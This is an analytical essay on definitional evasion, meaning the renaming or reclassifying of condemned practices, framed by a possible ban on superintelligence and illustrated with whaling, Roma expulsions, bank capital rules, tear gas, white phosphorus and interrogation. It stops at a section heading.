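# Definitional evasion and euphemism around stigmatized AI capabilities

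## What is definitional evasion?

In 2001 Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport, where they turned back passengers they thought would seek asylum, most of them Czech Roma. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their country of nationality. Britain argued that it owed these passengers nothing under the Convention because they had not left their country, and British courts repeatedly accepted that reading.

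Definitional evasion means keeping the substance of something condemned while arranging its name, definition or form so that it falls outside the condemned category. It often involves euphemism, the use of a milder name for an activity, but either can occur without the other. For example, a government can give its prisons a gentler name without changing any prisoner's legal position, and a company can evade a rule without inventing a new word.

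Definitional evasion is relevant to AI because some people now want to stigmatize superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners have sought a prohibition on developing it since 2025, most visibly in that October's Statement on Superintelligence. If building it became disgraceful or illegal, a developer who wanted to continue would have much the same options that Britain had in Prague.

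### Norms, taboos and written rules

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is law. A taboo is a norm so strong that breaking it is shameful whatever the benefit. Torture is taboo, so a government that practises it will usually deny it or call it something else, even if officials believe it works. Stigma is the discredit an actor or activity suffers once other people have placed it in a condemned category.

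Applying a stigmatizing label is a social act, and it can fail. Smetana and Onderco (2019), in *Bringing the outsiders in*, start from the sociologist Howard Becker's argument that deviance is a label others apply to an act, not a quality of the act itself. In their example, the United States tried to isolate Iran from the early 1990s, but European governments kept trading with it and began negotiating a cooperation agreement in 2002. European leaders took to calling Iran a "rogue" only after the International Atomic Energy Agency had listed 13 violations of its nuclear commitments in 2003 and sent the file to the UN Security Council in 2006. Even the most powerful state could not get the label accepted on its own. An accused party that persuades its audience to use another word may therefore escape the stigma without changing anything else.

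Turning a norm into law gives it a written text and sometimes a court to interpret it. The text makes the norm more precise, but it also lets people violate the norm with conduct that falls just outside the wording. Buzas (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, calls these mismatches between norm and law "norm-law gaps" and argues that they arise because lawmakers can only imperfectly translate a social norm into legal text. Drafters have to use general words and cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes leave a loophole on purpose to win signatures for a treaty. Almost any rule forbids some harmless conduct and permits some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

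The size of the gap depends partly on the drafting and partly on who interprets the text. A judge who interprets the treaty in light of its purpose will close much of the gap, while one who keeps to the literal wording will leave it open, as the British courts did.

### Keeping the letter, defeating the purpose

The political scientist Zoltan Buzas gives the fullest account of such conduct in *Evading international law* (2017). He defines evasion as intentionally complying with the letter of a law but not its purpose, in order to minimize inconvenient obligations in an arguably legal way. This is also called bad-faith compliance. Anyone who checks only whether states obey the text will count evasion as obedience, even though it can have the same effects as a breach.

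Whaling illustrates all four combinations of keeping or breaking a rule's letter and its purpose. Soviet fleets broke both by ignoring the quotas, size limits and closed seasons of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, while Australia honoured both. A state whose ships hunted past the end of the season because a storm had cut their radio contact would break the letter while meaning to serve the purpose, which is the opposite of evasion. Japan, on Buzas's reading, kept the letter and defeated the purpose. After the Convention's members voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, Japan turned to Article VIII, which lets each member issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. It killed more than 10,000 whales under two successive Antarctic programmes, the second of which produced two peer-reviewed papers.

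Japan had first tried to opt out under Article V, which lets a member avoid being bound by an amendment if it objects within 90 days, but it withdrew its objection under American pressure. The drafters intended states to have this option, and a state that uses it openly declares that it will not be bound. The drafters also included the research exemption deliberately, but they let each state judge its own science, which made it hard to tell use from abuse. When a treaty gives states too few ways to opt out, those that want to evade it find gaps the drafters did not intend.

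Evasion is harder to distinguish from honest disagreement, because the account depends on knowing a law's purpose. The whaling Convention began with two aims, conserving whale stocks and developing the whaling industry in an orderly way. Buzas treats conservation as primary because the membership came to see it that way over time, despite opposition from the whaling states. Yet there is scientific evidence that some whaling would be sustainable, and a person who still gives weight to the second aim will see less evasion in Japan's conduct. One reply is that treaties often state their purpose in the preamble, and that a broad purpose need not be vaguer than a broad article. This helps, but it does not settle cases in which a treaty's purposes conflict. Stimmer, in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, holds instead that actors can promote the reading of a norm that suits them only within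 the limits of the community's shared expectations. In 2014 the International Court of Justice read Article VIII in the light of the Convention's purpose, ruled against Japan and ordered it to revoke the permits. Japan proposed a new research programme within eight months.

Evasion takes legal skill, and actors tend to choose it when the alternatives are damaging, unavailable or useless. One example is France's removal of Roma migrants who had come from Romania and Bulgaria. European Union law gave them the right to travel and, subject to conditions, to stay, but French politicians regarded a welcoming policy as political suicide. In 2010 the government secretly singled out Roma for expulsion, until the press found out and the European Commission threatened legal action. Officials then relied on a scheme called "humanitarian aid for return", which paid 300 euros per adult and 100 per child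 to people who left "voluntarily", under the threat of expulsion if they stayed. The Commission suspended its action. Its vice-president had called France's treatment of the Roma a "disgrace", and human rights groups kept protesting. France had largely escaped legal accountability but still faced moral criticism, which is the pattern Buzas expects in general. This matters for taboos because they depend more on moral criticism than on courts, though the case doesn't settle whether repeated evasion weakens them.

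### Denial, concealment and adaptation

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) distinguishes three kinds of denial that people can use to evade a stigma. In literal denial, they deny the fact itself, for example by saying that there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, they admit the fact but dispute its category, calling forced expulsion a "transfer of populations" or torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and the category but reject what would normally follow from them, such as a duty to intervene.

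Cohen met several of these responses at once in the early 1990s, after working on a report about the torture of Palestinian detainees in Israel. Some people said it did not happen. Others attacked the organization behind the report, said something happened but was not torture, or argued that it was justified anyway. These positions contradict one another, but a government can benefit from all of them. In 1995 a detainee died after interrogators shook him violently by the shirt collar, and Israel's High Court declined to ban the practice. The next day Cohen heard two passengers on a bus arguing about what the lawyers meant by the Hebrew word for "shaking".

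Definitional evasion is interpretive denial, often supported by changes to the activity itself. Cohen notes that a denial can be true and that people can make one in good faith. He also describes states of mind between honesty and lying, in which people half know something and avoid learning the rest.

Erving Goffman's 1963 work on stigma concerns individuals. Goffman separated people whose stigma is already known from those who are "discreditable", a term EBSCO's *Social Stigmas* also uses. Discreditable people have a trait that would discredit them if it came out, but they can conceal it by managing what others learn. Some pass as "normal" with the help of misleading signs, like a man who cannot read but wears the glasses of an intellectual. The parallel with states and companies is close but incomplete, because Goffman's passer hides the trait, whereas a definitional evader can leave the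 activity in full view and hide only that it belongs to a certain category. Japan's whaling ships, for example, sailed openly, and the misleading sign was the word "research".

Jennifer Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, looks at what states do with a norm's own content when others accuse them of breaking it. Her case is Turkey's changing account, over six decades, of the Armenian genocide, and she finds four types of "rhetorical adaptation": norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signaling. China's handling of the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, gives an idea of each:

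- Disregard: China dismissed the draft principle outright in 2001.
- Interpretation: before the 2005 UN summit it accepted the principle but worked to confine it to four crimes that international law already covered.
- Avoidance: it later denied that the principle reached events in Myanmar.
- Signaling: after the 2011 intervention in Libya it promoted a concept of its own, "responsible protection", while it went on vetoing action against Syria.

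Definitional evasion happens through avoidance and interpretation, since both depend on where the norm's boundary lies. Speakers who use them also risk being held to their own conditions. China had insisted that any intervention should have the support of regional organizations and the authority of the Security Council. In 2011 Britain and the United States held it to those conditions over Libya, and China abstained instead of using its veto.

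### Five forms of evasion and one reverse move

Put together, these accounts yield five ways of keeping a condemned activity while leaving the condemned category.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Officials describe violent interrogation as "moderate physical pressure". |
| Narrowing the definition | Australia removed thousands of islands from its territory for immigration purposes, so that asylum seekers who landed there had arguably not arrived. |
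| Claiming an exempt purpose | Japan hunted whales under permits for scientific research. |
| Redesigning to sit just under a line | Banks wrote credit guarantees for 364 days and kept renewing them, because the rules made guarantees of more than a year costly. |
| Fragmentation | Banks passed loans to separate legal entities, which cut them into slices that together required less capital than the whole. |

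The last two come from banks' response to Basel I, a 1988 international standard that required a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank with a $100,000 pool of ordinary loans had to hold $8,000 against it. The bank could instead sell the pool to an entity it had set up, which divided the pool into securities ranked by risk. Defaults hit the bottom rank first. The bank guaranteed only that rank, and in the United States such a guarantee required a dollar of capital for each dollar guaranteed. If the bottom rank totaled $5,000, the bank held $5,000 of capital instead of $8,000 but still bore most of the default risk. According to Federal Reserve estimates, evading Basel I involved more than $200 billion.

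Unlike the other four, renaming is aimed at an audience. A 364-day contract gives a court a reason to decide differently, which a new word alone does not. Actors combine renaming with the other methods, as France did when it gave a humanitarian name to a scheme that also reclassified expulsions as voluntary departures.

In label dilution, by contrast, someone applies the condemned term to so many ordinary things that it no longer picks out what people meant to condemn. Smetana and Onderco note a scholarly argument that could have this effect, which holds that if breaking norms makes a state a "rogue", the word applies first of all to the United States. Noam Chomsky made the argument to criticize American power. A government that is building a forbidden weapon could use it to defend itself, because the label carries no stigma if every state is a rogue. Critics can also dilute a term by accident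 when they apply it to everything they dislike.

### Telling evasion from good-faith classification

Categories have real borderline cases that somebody has to classify. Evasion is intentional, so the relevant evidence is evidence of intent. Buzas draws it from what actors say and from conduct that makes little sense except as a way around a particular rule. The endlessly renewed 364-day guarantee is an example of such conduct. Four tests help distinguish evasion from ordinary classification.

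The first and most direct test is knowledge, or whether the people who chose the label believed it. A Japanese official said the aim of the whaling policy was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another", which does not describe a research question. A senior French official recalled that the government's method was to "strictly abide by European law, but still use all the margins", but this proves less because a careful lawyer with nothing to hide might say the same. Cohen's half-knowing officials are also hard to judge, since they may leave no record of a belief they deliberately avoided forming.

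Timing is easier to observe. Japan's first research whaling programme began in 1987, right after the moratorium took effect. Japan launched a second before the International Whaling Commission's scientists could assess the first, although the Commission had asked it to wait. Timing alone can mislead, because a new rule also prompts honest people to check what they are doing and reclassify it. A definition that an actor adopted years before the rule existed is good evidence of good faith.

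Secrecy is evidence of definitional evasion when the private classification differs from the public one. In August 2010, a confidential French memo told local officials to target Roma first when clearing camps and expelling migrants. After the memo leaked, the government dropped all mention of Roma and said it was committed to legal expulsions. Confidentiality alone is weak evidence, since states and companies keep many innocent secrets. Openness doesn't rule out evasion either, as the whaling fleet example shows.

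The remaining test is consistency, meaning whether an actor gives the same name to the same act when a rival performs it. Cohen opens his book with a passage from George Orwell, who wrote that nationalists have "the power of not seeing resemblances between similar sets of facts". A related check is whether a measure that is general on paper falls mainly on one group. Of the 10,600 people France repatriated in 2011, 8,692 were Romanians or Bulgarians. France keeps no statistics on ethnicity, but press reports and human rights organizations indicate that the great majority of the Romanians and Bulgarians it expelled were Roma. Outsiders can apply the consistency test without access to private papers, but it works only where more than one actor performs the act or the same actor has classified it before.

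## Why were tear gas and white phosphorus not called chemical weapons?

Armies have used tear gas and white phosphorus in wars long after most states had condemned chemical warfare. Both are harmful chemicals, but governments gave different reasons for not calling them chemical weapons. They have mostly defended tear gas by its purpose, arguing that a gas police use on rioters is not a war gas. When defending white phosphorus, they have pointed out that manufacturers design the shells to make smoke or light.

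The argument about tear gas predates the First World War. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". In 1905 the French army set up a secret commission to find chemicals that could drive defenders out of fortresses. Its instructions, reproduced in The Trench's *From irritant to tear-gas*, were to find gases the agreement did not cover, "neither asphyxiating nor deleterious" but so foul that nobody could hold a position in them. The commission tested about 30 substances, rejected most as too aggressive and settled on ethyl bromoacetate, which makes the eyes stream. The Paris police adopted it in 1912 for use against armed gangs barricaded in buildings, and French soldiers fired it at the Germans in August 1914. The commission plainly chose its gas to fit the wording of the ban, though that wording also led it to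 a milder gas than it might otherwise have chosen.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". The equally authentic French text has *similaires* where the English has "other", and Americans who wanted to exclude tear gas argued that the ban covered only gases similar to the poisonous ones. France and Britain rejected this in 1930, declaring that the two texts meant the same thing and covered tear gas. According to Arms Control Law's *'Tear-gas': authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020), the American position came from former members of the US Chemical Warfare Service, who promoted tear gas to police forces in the 1920s partly to defeat ratification of the Protocol. This definition began as a way around the treaty, so its age is not the sign of good faith it would usually be. The United States did not ratify the Protocol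 until 1975.

By then the United States had fought a war using CS, a powder that causes streaming eyes, a racking cough and difficulty breathing. *The Military Value and Political Implications of the Use of Riot Control*, an American analysis from about 1970, traces how its use spread. In March 1965 the *New York Times* reported that South Vietnamese troops were using tear gas in operations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that he expected its use "only in those situations involving riot control or situations analogous to riot control". American forces then used none for five months. On 5 September, against standing policy, a Marine commander used CS to clear a tunnel that he believed held women and children as well as Viet Cong fighters. About 400 people came out, 17 of them armed, and no civilians were injured. A board of inquiry approved of his decision, and the military soon adopted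 a policy of wider use without announcing it.

Most later uses of the gas were unlike the one in the tunnel. Troops fired CS from grenade launchers and howitzers, and helicopters dropped it in 55-gallon drums to make base camps uninhabitable. CS purchases for Southeast Asia rose from 253,000 pounds in fiscal 1965 to more than 6 million in fiscal 1969. Units also used the gas to make conventional weapons deadlier. On the Bon Son plain in May 1967, an American division combined CS with air strikes and an assault by infantry and tanks, killing 74 enemy soldiers. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant reported that the gas had made his men leave their positions, which increased their losses.

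The analysis found few cases in which anyone had used CS mainly to spare civilians, because villagers had usually left before the fighting began. It was not neutral, since it favored a US phase-out of the gas, but its examples came from the army. It also described "riot control munitions" as a euphemism. The purpose Rusk had described changed within two years, but the name stayed the same.

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare that the Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of all toxic chemicals in war. When President Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970, Secretary of State William Rogers wrote that the United States still understood it not to prohibit riot control agents. Britain, which was using CS tear gas in Northern Ireland, held that the Protocol covered CN, an older tear gas, but not CS.

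President Ford's compromise was Executive Order 11850, which he signed in April 1975 as the United States ratified the Protocol. It ruled out being the first side to use tear gas in a war, "except in defensive military modes to save lives", and it required the president's approval in advance. The order gave four examples of acceptable use:

- riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
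- attacks in which the enemy hides behind civilians, if gas could reduce civilian casualties
- rescues of downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protection of convoys behind the lines from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

Ford renounced most of the ways troops had used CS in Vietnam, but he did so "as a matter of national policy", which preserved the claim that international law had never required the change.

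### The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, set a much broader ban. Its annexes list known agents, but the ban applies whether or not a chemical is listed. Whether a canister of CS is a chemical weapon depends on several definitions read together.

Article II(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Under Article II(1), every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Article II(9) permits peaceful purposes (such as medicine and farming), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity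 as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

Tear gas is a riot control agent, which Article II(7) defines as an unlisted chemical that rapidly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. Article I(5) forbids states to use these agents "as a method of warfare". The convention does not define that phrase or "law enforcement".

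American officials argued that the general purpose criterion did not cover tear gas. Ambassador Stephen Ledogar told the Senate in April 1994 that the treaty defines riot control agents separately to show that they "are not considered chemical weapons". On this view, Article I(5) is the only limit on them. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied that June in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. They pointed out that a chemical with temporary disabling effects necessarily causes "temporary incapacitation". Riot control agents are therefore a kind of toxic chemical, and the general purpose criterion applies to them as it does to nerve gas.

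The text favours Meselson's side, though the American reading does explain why Article I(5) exists. If the general rule already forbids tear gas in war, a separate ban on it looks redundant. Chayes and colleagues replied that the drafters repeated the rule to avoid another dispute with the United States, which had spent decades denying that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas. The American reading also makes part of Article II(9) redundant, because there would be no reason to list riot control among the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals if riot control agents were not toxic chemicals.

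Much of the practical difference is in what a state may own. On the American reading, a state may build, test and keep a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with CS as long as it never fires them in war. Chayes and colleagues considered the permitted purposes in turn. A few shells might help train troops to operate in gas, but a whole stockpile would not, and howitzers have no place in policing. On their reading, the shells would be chemical weapons from the day the factory filled them, and the state would have to declare and destroy them.

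### What counts as a "method of warfare"?

The two sides disagreed less about use in the field than their dispute over the label suggests. Chayes and colleagues proposed that "method of warfare" should cover any use of a chemical's toxicity against enemy combatants, and against other people if the aim was a specific military objective. They thought this definition would permit "virtually all presently intended" American uses.

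Two weeks later, President Clinton (1994) gave the official American interpretation in *Message to the Senate on the Impact of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He accepted that the treaty prohibited using tear gas where the targets were all combatants, but held that it did not restrict tear gas in peacetime operations or against noncombatants for riot control and similar purposes. He also accepted that the treaty ruled out tear gas where soldiers and civilians were mixed, even for a humanitarian rescue. But he attributed this last point to "the current international understanding" and added that the United States would not consider itself bound if that understanding changed.

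The concession did not last. As a condition of ratification in 1997, the Senate barred the president from changing Executive Order 11850, which permits tear gas in some wartime situations, such as when civilians are used to screen attacks. It also required him to certify that American forces could use tear gas, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party. Congress later declared it national policy that "riot control agents are not chemical weapons". Article XXII of the Convention allows no reservations to its main text, so these conditions bind American officials but don't change what the treaty requires.

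In 2003 President George W. Bush authorized riot control agents in Iraq under specific circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq* records the Pentagon's argument that using them defensively to save lives was not using them "as a method of warfare". Critics answered that Iraqi soldiers had gas masks and civilians did not. Britain, a coalition partner bound by the same treaty, refused to use them, and its defence secretary called them "non-lethal chemical weapons". Ballard's *Convention in Peril?* recounts that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained of a legal "straitjacket". The authorization seems to have been little used. Ballard reports one use, against rioting inmates at a detention centre near Mosul in 2007, which nearly every reading of the treaty would allow.

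A single CS grenade shows where the readings part.

| Use of the grenade | US view of the Geneva Protocol, 1970 | Executive Order 11850 | Clinton | Chayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards put down a riot by prisoners of war | Lawful | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Troops rescue a pilot from a crowd of civilians and enemy soldiers | Lawful | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the international understanding changes | Forbidden, because it would gas enemy combatants |
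| Troops clear enemy soldiers from a bunker | Lawful | Not among the examples | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rescue is the hard case, and it resembles the tunnel of September 1965, where gas probably saved lives. Chayes and colleagues would forbid gas even then. They argued that an exception for good intentions would invite self-serving claims, and that civilians disabled by gas have trouble finding shelter from gunfire. The record from Vietnam supports both arguments. The use of gas in the tunnel helped bring about a policy that soon covered bunkers and base camps, and the 1970 analysis warned that CS could drive villagers out of their household bomb shelters and into the line of fire. However, a commander who obeys the ban may have to use bullets or explosives instead.

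### A police purpose with a different drug

Chayes and colleagues also saw a gap in the term "law enforcement". States must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but not those they hold for other police purposes. Several governments were already developing new disabling drugs. The three proposed that only riot control agents, whose effects are brief, should count as a type of chemical suited to police work, with an exception for chemicals used to carry out a court's sentence.

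Governments had not adopted that rule when armed rebels took hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre in October 2002. Russian special forces ended the siege with an aerosolized drug, which Ballard identifies as fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. The drug killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Russia presented the operation as law enforcement using a chemical that was not on any of the treaty's lists, and Ballard concluded that Russia had seemingly stayed within its rights.

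Russia's claimed purpose was real, since freeing hostages in its own capital is law enforcement in any ordinary sense, and Meselson's side would have agreed that Russia had jurisdiction. But the treaty also required the type of chemical to be consistent with that purpose, and nobody had settled what that meant for a drug that could stop people breathing.

The Convention's members settled part of this question 19 years later. On 1 December 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to treat the aerosolized use of such drugs as inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, published the decision as *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). The decision drew on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that these drugs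 do not meet the definition of a riot control agent because they act mainly on the central nervous system instead of briefly irritating the senses. As aerosols, they can also have a very small margin between a disabling dose and a lethal one. It is hard to keep the dose within that margin because a cloud spreads unevenly, people vary in their response, and the police need the drug to work fast.

The members narrowed an exemption without amending the treaty by showing that the chemical could not be used safely for the purpose its users claimed. The decision covers only aerosols and leaves other permitted purposes alone. It also leaves tear gas alone, which made it easier for the United States to lead the effort. Afterwards, the State Department said countries could not hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing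 Aerosol nerve agents* (2021). An American compliance review, the *Condition 10(C) Report*, names Russia and Iran as the countries behind that concern. Ballard cites a 2007 British Medical Association report that found evidence that several NATO states, including the United States, had also shown interest in such chemicals.

### CS in Ukrainian trenches

The dispute in Ukraine has been more about facts than about how to classify tear gas. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a front-line trench and in the soil beside it. OPCW (2025) confirmed CS or its chemical traces in all the grenades recovered from a set of dugouts, and in soil and vegetation where they had lain. In June 2025 the organization found CS in seven more samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again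 finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

These findings established that CS was present on the battlefield, but not who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation of a September 2024 attack. The investigation relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. Ukraine has counted about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, by its own records.

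On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to halt its alleged use of riot-control gas. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports that Western intelligence agencies believe Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and into the open, where they can be shot. American units used CS in much the same way at Bon Son.

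Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication from a defunct channel. That is a literal denial in Cohen's sense. Russia did not argue that armies may use tear gas in trenches, and neither the Clinton reading nor Meselson's would have allowed that defense.

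The old disagreement over the term "chemical weapon" persists. The OPCW, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons*, holds that tear gas and similar agents are "considered chemical weapons if used as a method of warfare". In 2024 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Convention by using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Under its reading of Article I(5), the United States could condemn the tear gas without calling it a chemical weapon.

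### White phosphorus and "primarily designed"

White phosphorus catches fire in air, burns at about 815°C and gives off thick smoke. Armies use it to hide troop movements, mark targets and light up the ground at night. Because it dissolves in fat, it burns deep into flesh, and any left in a wound can reignite when a doctor removes the dressing. Burns over a tenth of the body are often fatal.

The treaty most often applied to white phosphorus, Protocol III to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers incendiary weapons rather than poisons. It applies to any munition "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". It excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as illuminants, tracers, smoke and signalling systems.

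Negotiators wrote the Protocol on incendiary weapons with napalm in mind. Human Rights Watch's *An Overdue Review* (2017) traces its wording to public anger over napalm, of which American and South Vietnamese forces dropped about 388,000 tons between 1963 and 1973. Mexico, Sweden and many non-aligned states wanted to ban all incendiary weapons, but the Western powers and the Soviet bloc would not accept this. The Protocol instead restricts the use of incendiaries near civilians but does not protect soldiers, and its rules are weaker for incendiaries fired from the ground than for those dropped from the air.

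Napalm bombs clearly fit the definition because they are built to burn. White phosphorus shells mostly fall outside it. The American M825E1 artillery round scatters burning wedges of phosphorus over a radius of about 125 metres, yet defence experts describe it as a smoke munition. "Primarily designed" most naturally refers to the purpose the developer and manufacturer intended, so firing the round at people does not change its classification.

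### The Fallujah denial

American forces fired white phosphorus during the assault on the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. In December the State Department said they had used it "very sparingly", firing it into the air to light up enemy positions and not at enemy fighters. By this account, the shells were illuminants, which Protocol III exempts, although the United States had not yet joined the Protocol.

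*The Use of White Phosphorus Munitions by U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* (Fidler, 2005) quotes an article by American officers in the spring 2005 issue of *Field Artillery*, an army journal. The officers called white phosphorus "a potent psychological weapon" and described "shake and bake" missions, which used it to flush insurgents out of trenches and holes so that high explosives could kill them. When an Italian documentary accused the United States in November 2005 of using illegal chemical weapons, the government first repeated its claim that troops had used white phosphorus for illumination, then had to retract it. A Pentagon spokesman told the BBC that troops had used it as "an incendiary weapon against enemy combatants".

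The false statement does not prove deliberate evasion, because diplomats may have repeated what others told them. The officers certainly acted as if they had nothing to hide. Two other documents are harder for the government to explain. Press stories at the time described American intelligence reports that Saddam Hussein had used "white phosphorus chemical weapons" against Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. The government seems to fail the consistency test here, although an intelligence report is not a legal opinion and Fidler mentions these reports only at second hand. Stronger evidence comes from a 1999 American military handbook, written for the government's own side, which stated that using white phosphorus against personnel violated the law of land warfare.

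### The case that it is not a chemical weapon

The officials were inconsistent, but their legal case is strong. Lawfare's *The Jus in Bello of White Phosphorus* starts from the principle that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, so a critic has to find a prohibition.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not easily cover white phosphorus. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical harms people through its "chemical action on life processes", as a nerve agent does when it interferes with the body's own chemistry. White phosphorus harms them mainly with heat. This heat comes from a chemical reaction, but so does the heat from gunpowder, so the reaction alone does not make white phosphorus a chemical weapon. The article reports finding no recorded case in modern war of a state deliberately using white phosphorus for its toxicity. Fidler adds that the Convention permits military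 uses that do not depend on toxic properties, such as smoke, illumination and burning.

Protocol III does not forbid the Fallujah missions either. Lawfare argues that the shells clearly fall within the exclusion for smoke and illumination. Even if the exclusion did not cover them, the Protocol protects civilians and would have allowed an attack on insurgents. States intended that limit, so "loophole" is the wrong word for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says customary law forbids aiming incendiaries at people when a less harmful weapon would put them out of action, but the military manuals of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Denmark and Australia contain no such special rule.

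The article also points out that it is unlawful to aim any weapon at civilians or fire it indiscriminately. Investigators who argue about whether white phosphorus is "chemical" may neglect to ask who was in the area being shelled.

Lawfare counts it as important that white phosphorus appears on none of the Convention's lists, but under the general purpose criterion this does not matter. The substance is also toxic in its own right and can cause organ failure once it enters the bloodstream. The phrase "shake and bake" does not settle whether the insurgents fled the fire or the choking smoke. If they fled the fire, the gunners used an incendiary, but if they fled the smoke, the gunners used it much as others use tear gas, and Article I(5) may apply. Fidler thought fire more likely, partly because the shells seem to have burst in the open air, though the gunners themselves may never have distinguished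 between the two.

As Fidler notes in passing, the Convention forbade using tear gas against the men in those trenches, even though it would probably have done them less direct harm than white phosphorus did.

### Human Rights Watch's alternative

Before a 2011 review of the treaty, Human Rights Watch proposed to define incendiary weapons by what they do. The definition would cover any munition that tends to have the substantial effect of causing burns and starting fires through chemical combustion, even if it was designed as a smokescreen. States that wanted an exemption would have to show that the burning was minimal and incidental.

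The main evidence came from Gaza, where Israel fired about 200 white phosphorus munitions into populated areas during its 2008–2009 operation, killing at least 12 civilians. On 17 January 2009, three shells burst over a UN school in Beit Lahiya where 1,600 people were sheltering, killing two sleeping brothers and setting a classroom on fire. The Israeli military first denied using white phosphorus, then admitted using it as a smokescreen, which it called "standard and legal". Israel had made a similar admission about its 2006 war in Lebanon. Outsiders cannot easily disprove a claim that a shell was fired for its smoke, because the same shell makes smoke and sets fires every time it bursts. Human Rights Watch wanted a definition that did not depend on disproving such claims.

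This rule would take a useful option away from armies. The Israeli military argued that smoke had often let it avoid using explosives, which would have done more damage. The United States made a similar argument when it joined Protocol III in 2009. It reserved the right to use incendiaries among civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives, and 17 states objected. Like Executive Order 11850, the reservation accepts a restriction but exempts uses meant to save lives, and it lets the user decide which uses qualify.

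By 2017 more states supported a review, and that November the treaty's members set aside time to discuss Protocol III. In the year before, the US-led coalition had fired white phosphorus in cities in Iraq and Syria.

### Purpose, design and effect

A definition based on purpose can cover chemicals invented after it was drafted, so nobody can evade it by changing a molecule. But only the user knows the purpose for certain. Rusk, the Pentagon in 2003 and the Russian special forces could all cite policing or rescue, in some cases truthfully. The Convention's condition on types and quantities helps because an inspector can count howitzer shells without knowing the user's intent.

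A munition's design is easier to establish in advance than its use, because drawings and manuals describe it. But the manufacturer writes the manual, and a munition with several uses nearly always has a respectable one to list first. A classification based on design also stays the same when evidence of other uses emerges. When the Pentagon admitted that it had fired white phosphorus at people, it changed its account of the battle, but the shells were still classed as smoke shells.

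A definition based on a weapon's effects is the hardest to evade by renaming the weapon, since a burn is the same whatever the shell is called. But the worst evidence tends to arrive after someone has been hurt, and many ordinary munitions also start fires. Human Rights Watch relied on the word "substantial" to exclude those munitions, and governments could argue over that word as they have argued over "primarily".

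The Chemical Weapons Convention combines two of these approaches. It counts a chemical as a weapon because of its effects, unless the user has a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. In 2021, this let members use evidence about the drugs' effects to reject the purpose Russia had claimed for using them in Moscow. Protocol III has no comparable step. A smoke shell is exempt before anyone fires it, and it stays exempt even if it bursts over a school and burns people.

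## How did "enhanced interrogation" work, and on whom?

American law defines torture by how much pain an official causes and whether the official meant to cause it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA wanted to question al-Qaeda suspects with methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Government lawyers read the legal definition of torture so narrowly that it did not cover these methods, and officials called them "enhanced interrogation". Interrogators and their superiors needed this reading because it affected whether they could go to prison. The phrase was for the public and had no legal effect.

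### How the lawyers read "severe"

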